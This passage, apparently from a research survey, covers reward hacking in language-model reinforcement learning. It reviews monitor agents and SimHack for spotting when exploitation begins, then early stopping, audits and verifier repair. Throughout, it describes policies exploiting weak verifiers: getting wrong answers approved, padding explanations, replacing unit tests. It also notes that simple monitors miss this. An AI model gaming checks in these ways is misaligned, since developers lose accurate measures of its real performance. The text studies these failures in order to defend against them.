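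Wang and colleagues' agent reads prompts, responses and training scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bonuses. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses what shortcut the policy has learned, counts how often that shortcut appears and narrows down when it began to spread. The best version of the agent detected exploitation in all six runs and came within 16 steps of the reference onset in five. Simpler monitors that read responses one at a time missed the exploitation in three runs.

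The agent's comparison relies on some responses from after the exploit has spread, so it is better suited to choosing a saved checkpoint afterwards than to stopping a run in time. All six runs involved exploitation, so these results do not give a false-alarm rate. True reward may also peak before or after the onset of exploitation.

### Predicting exploitation before it spreads

SimHack predicts the onset of hacking without running the planned training. For each programming problem, it tracks the probabilities that the policy's response is correct, a hack or something else. It uses earlier runs to estimate how a reward for a response to one problem changes the responses to others, then simulates a new run many times. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted onsets for eight new training setups with a 4-billion-parameter model.

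Five real runs of each new setup estimated its median onset less accurately than SimHack did, with an error of 23.5%. Five runs are a small sample when onset varies this much. But a developer who wants to stop before exploitation takes over in most runs needs to estimate an earlier point, such as the step by which only a fifth of runs have reached onset. On Deng and colleagues' measure for this, SimHack's error was only slightly lower than that of five real runs (7.9% against 8.3%).

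The policy may also reach SimHack's 50% threshold for onset well after true reward has peaked, so a lower threshold would suit early stopping better. The method requires a detector for each specific exploit, so it cannot detect exploits nobody has thought of.

EleutherAI researchers tried to measure exploits while they were still too rare to count. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on examples of exploits without reasoning, then let the copy write reasoning before its answers. They gave the opening words of that reasoning to the original model and measured how often an exploit followed. To estimate how often the original model would exploit the task unprompted, they weighted each result by how likely that model was to write those words itself.

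The estimates were far too low early in training. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, but the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. Early exploits mostly followed ordinary reasoning, while the method searched for exploits that began with an intention to cheat. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44.

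The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. An exploit later exceeded 10% of responses in six cases but not in ten others, and the trend separated the two groups. But this was an easy test, because eight of those ten cases came from models that had never trained on exploits. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning on known exploits instead of reinforcement learning, so the results do not show that the method would work when a policy discovers an exploit for itself.

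### When stopping helps

The value of stopping early depends on how the best checkpoint compares with the final one and with what training on a better verifier could have achieved. The table gives approximate true scores out of 100 for three experiments described earlier.

| Experiment | Start | Best checkpoint | End | With a better verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned mathematics judge (Huang and colleagues) | 41 | 56 | Collapsed | 57 |
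| Arithmetic with near misses accepted, Qwen (Egashira and colleagues) | 21 | 69 | 69 | 86 |
| Padded explanations (Arunkumar and colleagues) | 73 | 73 | 65 | 87 |

Early stopping would have helped most with the mathematics judge, where a developer who stopped before about iteration 450 would have kept nearly all the available gain. Even a few hundred audits would have been enough to detect the collapse, if the developer had saved earlier checkpoints.

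In the arithmetic run, stopping on the plateau would have saved computing time but not improved accuracy. Stopping early also helps little when the hack share is constant, as in Zhang's experiment with weak unit tests, where no checkpoint had a clearly lower hack share than the others.

With padded explanations, the best checkpoint was probably close to the starting model. Stopping early would have avoided the damage but left the policy with almost none of the 14 points it could have gained. Audits can still identify the least harmful checkpoint in such a run, but even that checkpoint may not improve enough on the starting model to justify the training.

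A temporary change can also mislead a developer. The decline in test replacement in the LeetCode runs could have done so, as could the early fall in true reward in the arithmetic run with a trigger that worked 80% of the time. Spreading audits over a longer period would help in both cases, but only if the developer keeps the run going long enough to see whether the change lasts.

### Repairing the verifier and continuing

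Early stopping leaves the verifier's error in place, so the next run can exploit it again. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that earned reward when an evaluator approved its solutions. Accuracy improved, then collapsed as the model learned to get wrong solutions approved. Stopping when validation accuracy peaked could avoid the collapse, but giving the evaluator the correct answers to as few as 1% of the prompts prevented it and let training continue.

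Developers can also repair a verifier during a run. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine responses periodically and write penalties for bad habits the reward model seemed to encourage. A judge then applied the penalties to every response. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training stayed useful for longer and produced better models.

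Audits can be used to correct training as well as to choose a checkpoint. Moya and colleagues add a correction to each update that makes audited false positives less likely. Some false positives resemble correct responses, so the correction could make those correct responses less likely too. To avoid this, they remove the part of the correction that would slow the growth of verifier reward. If the verifier accepts every correct response, any probability the correction removes from false positives then goes to correct responses.

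In their digit-replacement task, accuracy reached 95.2% when they audited a quarter of accepted responses, only 2 points lower than when they audited all of them. Without the correction, it was 2.2%. Their proof does not guarantee this result for partial audits, which work only if the audited false positives are similar enough to the rest. The audits also took little effort, because a program could check every digit.

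With human graders, this approach could cost much more than choosing a checkpoint. A run of 400 steps with 256 responses per step and 60% acceptance produces about 61,000 accepted responses, so auditing a quarter of them takes more than 15,000 judgements, whereas auditing 400 responses from each of 20 checkpoints takes 8,000. The extra cost makes sense when a policy starts exploiting the verifier early and would otherwise learn little of the task, but less so when it gets most of the available gain before it starts exploiting the verifier.

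A repair may also be incomplete. Gupta and Joshi report that fine-tuning a judge to reject known exploits reduced the average number of false positives in ten training runs from 655 to 42, but a new search still found strings that the repaired judge wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. A developer may even replace a correct verifier with a worse one. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) describes how this can happen when a verifier checks one component of a task but the audit measures how well the verifier predicts overall success. As the policy improves, its remaining failures may come from other components, so a correct verifier can score poorly in the audit.

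Stopping and repair therefore work well together. A developer can save and audit checkpoints, return to one from before the exploit spread, and continue training with a repaired verifier. Returning to an earlier checkpoint matters because a better verifier may not help a policy that has already collapsed, as happened with the overoptimized policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.
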